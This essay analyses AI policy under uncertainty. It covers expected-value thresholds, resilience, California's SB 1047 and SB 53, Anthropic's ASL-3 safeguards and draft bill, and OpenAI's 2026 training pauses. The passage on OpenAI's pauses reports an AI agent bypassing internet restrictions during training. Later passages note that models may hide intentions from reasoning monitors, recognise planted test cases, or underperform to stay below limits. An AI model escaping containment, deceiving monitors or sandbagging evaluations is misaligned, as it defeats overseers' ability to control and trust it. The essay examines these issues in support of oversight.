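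### Measures that help at any level of risk

A measure that brings ordinary benefits needs less support from the probability of catastrophe. If B is what it is worth even when there is no danger, the break-even formula becomes

p > (C − B) / (rL)

Suppose better security for power companies and hospitals costs 1 and removes 5% of the risk from the new system. If its only benefit were protection against catastrophe, it would be worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe was above 10%. If it also prevented 0.9 in losses from ordinary crime, that threshold would fall to 1%. If it prevented more than 1 in such losses, the government should pay for it even if the catastrophe were impossible.

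This is the main attraction of resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They also think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

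They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to people for whom preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Resilience is better funded than the word "neglected" suggests. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

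Resilience affects the last two probabilities in the advisers' chain, that a hostile system could succeed and that people would fail to stop it. If resilience lowered each from 50% to 45%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 8.1%, but the one-year hold would still be worth about 3 more than immediate approval. Resilience is therefore a good complement to a restriction, but it can replace one only if it removes most of the risk.

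How much resilience can help depends on the kind of harm. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack. If an AI took permanent control, there would be no recovery, so resilience would help only by preventing the takeover or making it harder. People who expect AI to face the usual human and organisational obstacles will expect this to work well, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not, because they are thinking of a system far more capable than any human.

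### Who has to prove what

A government considering restrictions on AI has to decide what happens when nobody can confirm whether the danger is real. California has tried two approaches.

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. According to the legislature's analysis, which Druzin and colleagues quote, the bill was meant to reduce the risk from models so advanced that they are "not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

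A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. Like the earlier bill, it requires developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. The law still covers unconfirmed dangers, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. But developers only have to explain how they assess and manage such a risk, and can then release the model.

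Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, supported SB 53, says transparency was the right policy while people could not tell what form the dangers would take. He thinks that time has passed, mainly because a Claude model was able to find serious weaknesses in computer security. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that outside experts test the most advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI research that speeds up the other three. It also proposed letting the government block a model if it judged the risk unacceptable based on the results.

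Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress that would set a much higher standard. Under the draft, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Text | Who has to show what | What happens if nobody can settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer must be able to defend the risk as reasonable | The developer may have to hold the model back |
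| SB 53 | Nobody has to prove danger or safety, but the developer must disclose its plans and incidents | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Outsiders test the model and the government judges the risk | The result depends on how much risk the government accepts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release the model |

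Whether an unconfirmable risk could meet the draft bill's standard depends on what has to be imminent. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was likely soon, it would almost certainly lose. If the court required a probability above 50%, the advisers' 10% would be far too low. A failed test with a likelihood ratio of 10, like the one described earlier, would raise the probability to 53%, but a dangerous system would pass that test nine times in ten. The court would also have to allow the release of a system with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe, even though approving it would have an expected value of −68.

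The government could argue instead that the risk is imminent, even if the catastrophe is not. A system that goes on sale tomorrow with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe creates a risk tomorrow, although the harm might come years later. A court could stop the release if it accepted both this argument and a probability based largely on judgement. Developers would dispute both.

The draft's standard is better suited to dangers that experts can demonstrate. A government could show a judge that a model had broken into a realistic copy of a bank's network, but not what the model would do with a real chance of taking power. If Congress wanted the law to cover loss of control, it could let a court order a short, renewable hold when there was credible evidence of danger and outside testers could not rule it out. The court would still protect the company from an arbitrary decision, but the government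 would no longer have to prove what the model would do.

### Safeguards for a danger that nobody could rule out

Anthropic adopted a standard of this kind for itself before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule it out, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

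Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people tried to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. This made the danger more credible, but it did not settle whether any participant could have built a weapon, because the decisive test would have been a real attack.

The safeguards were narrow. Anthropic added filters that block detailed help with such weapons and tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Most users would seldom notice either. The filters needed extra computing power, and an earlier research version had raised the cost of running a model by about 24%. Some scientists also had legitimate questions refused.

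Acting early let Anthropic find faults in the safeguards and make them less inconvenient for users before it was sure that it needed them. The absence of an attack would not show whether Opus 4 had been dangerous, because the safeguards might have prevented one. The evidence for lifting them therefore had to come from further tests of the model's abilities. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if those tests showed the model to be below the threshold.

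"We cannot rule it out" is a good trigger for measures that impose as little burden as these, but it would be a poor one for a long hold, at least if the danger were loss of control. Nobody knows how to rule out loss of control for a highly capable system, so the trigger would apply to every such system regardless of the strength of the evidence, and the hold would amount to a ban. The burden of proof in the Wingspread statement leads to the same difficulty.

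### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were responses to events that had already happened. After a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and announced the pause in August. It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

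Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new system designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, an unresolved question would lead to a release.

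This is reasonable because a short pause loses so little. If a year's hold causes a loss of 1, a day's pause causes a loss of about 0.0027. If the pause would prevent the catastrophe that the alarm was about, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that catastrophe was above one in 73,000. Staff could therefore reasonably respond to thousands of false alarms. The weak point is that the monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which Fortune notes does not always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

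The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During a training run, an AI agent had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. The incident showed that the barrier between the models and the outside world could be bypassed, although nobody had shown that the agent intended harm.

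OpenAI has said only that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On the invented government's scale, an 11-day pause would count as a loss of 0.03. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, the pause would be worthwhile if it removed 0.15% of the risk. At a probability of 0.38%, it would have to remove about 4%. That is a lot to expect from 11 days, although repairing a known hole in the barrier might achieve it.

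During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further large training run that rewards models for good results. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a full argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation already use them. But OpenAI described safety cases for AI as an aspiration, and it resumed training three days later. So it must have restarted because it was satisfied with its repairs, rather than because it had completed a safety case.

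The rules that followed deal mostly with containment. In October, OpenAI said that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

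These barriers are sensible responses to what the incident revealed, and engineers can test them by trying to break through. They reduce a system's opportunity to do harm, the part of the danger that people can check most directly. But they don't show what the agent would have done with more freedom, and a system that behaves well inside the new barrier may do so only because it can't get out.

### Conditions for lifting a limit

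The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets the most demanding condition for lifting a limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

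The ban is formally temporary, but scientists might never reach the consensus needed to lift it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of discussion changed few people's estimates of the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no decisive test is possible before a superintelligence exists, scientists would have to agree on a theory of how one would behave without having observed it. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists would make a consensus, or who would count them.

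In the invented case, whether the prohibition is worthwhile depends on its length. If research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year and each year of prohibition costs 1, a prohibition of up to 19 years is better than immediate approval. A prohibition of 20 years or more is worse, because the costs keep growing after almost all the risk has gone. Supporters of the statement could fairly answer that superintelligence is much more dangerous than the system in this example. Their case would still be stronger if they said what research they expect to produce a consensus, and what should happen if it doesn't.

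OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes a more flexible approach. It argues that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

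The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a good condition because researchers can test it by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. It is also demanding, because AISI has found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A model that recognised the planted examples could still make the monitors look better than they are.

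However, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises only after a demonstration of safety is a real restriction, but it is a fair description of the proposal until somebody specifies the first limit and who would check compliance.

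Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each word fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's results on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

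Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's first point was that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. The same model will have a lower loss on repetitive code than on unusual code, so a company close to a limit could avoid reaching it by choosing a harder test.

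Kaplan also objects that perplexity describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

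An outside body could solve the problem of comparing companies fairly simply, by testing every company's models on the same secret set of texts. The second objection is more serious, because a limit meant to make AI safer could change how companies build it and make it more dangerous. Measuring the finished model on a range of tasks would be better, although a model might then deliberately do badly to stay below the limit. Kaplan's post also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see whether the measurements were honest.

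### How a measure can fail

Some triggers would trip too late. A law that allowed a pause only after an AI system had caused mass deaths would be useless against a system whose first attack succeeded. Before adopting a trigger, a government should ask how likely the trigger is to trip in time if the danger is real. Suppose the government in the invented case approves the system immediately but installs a tripwire that never gives a false alarm. If the tripwire gets a fifth of dangerous systems withdrawn before they do harm, it is worth 3.4, slightly less than the 4 the government would gain from the hold. It would match the hold if it caught 24% of them in time. A tripwire is worth nothing against a danger that gives no warning, so if the government acts against such a danger, it has to act on its prior.

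The opposite mistake is to set a hold that can never be lifted, usually because the condition for lifting it requires proof of safety where no such proof is possible. The break-even formula gives a better rule. Another year of the hold is worthwhile only while p × r is above 0.5%, where p is the remaining risk and r is the share of it that another year's work would remove. The hold can therefore end either because the system has become safe enough or because more research would remove too little of the remaining risk.

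Suppose the risk has fallen to 7.5% after one year, but researchers expect to remove only 5% of the remaining risk in the next year. The product of these two figures is about 0.4%, so the government should end the hold and approve the system, since 7.5% is below the 15% at which refusal becomes better. If the risk were still 18% and research had slowed in the same way, the government should end the hold and refuse the system. Another year would lower the risk only to about 17%, so the government would bear the losses from the delay and still have to refuse. At that rate of progress, even a much longer hold would be worth less than refusal. A hold should have a date on which the government must make this choice, because otherwise it will continue by default.

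Whether a hold ends or continues by default matters most when a year has produced no useful evidence. A hold that lapses unless the government renews it favours the developer, while one that lasts until the developer proves its case favours caution. If the advisers' estimate is still well above the break-even probability, the government has a reason to renew the hold even though it has learned nothing new.

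Finally, rivals may evade the measure. Suppose three companies are about to release equally dangerous systems that together create the 10% risk, and the hold applies to only one company. The hold then removes a twelfth of the total risk instead of a quarter, so its break-even probability rises from 2% to 6%. It would still be justified at a 10% risk, but not at the AI experts' 3%. If the other two companies sped up to take advantage of the delay, the hold might not be justified at all.

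OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic answered that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had no good way to check. Under a common rule, both companies would have had to show the same kind of evidence to the same evaluators. A government that cannot yet get its rivals to accept a pause could begin by seeking agreement on incident reports and outside tests, which would reduce a company's lead less and help reveal whether anyone was breaking a later agreement.
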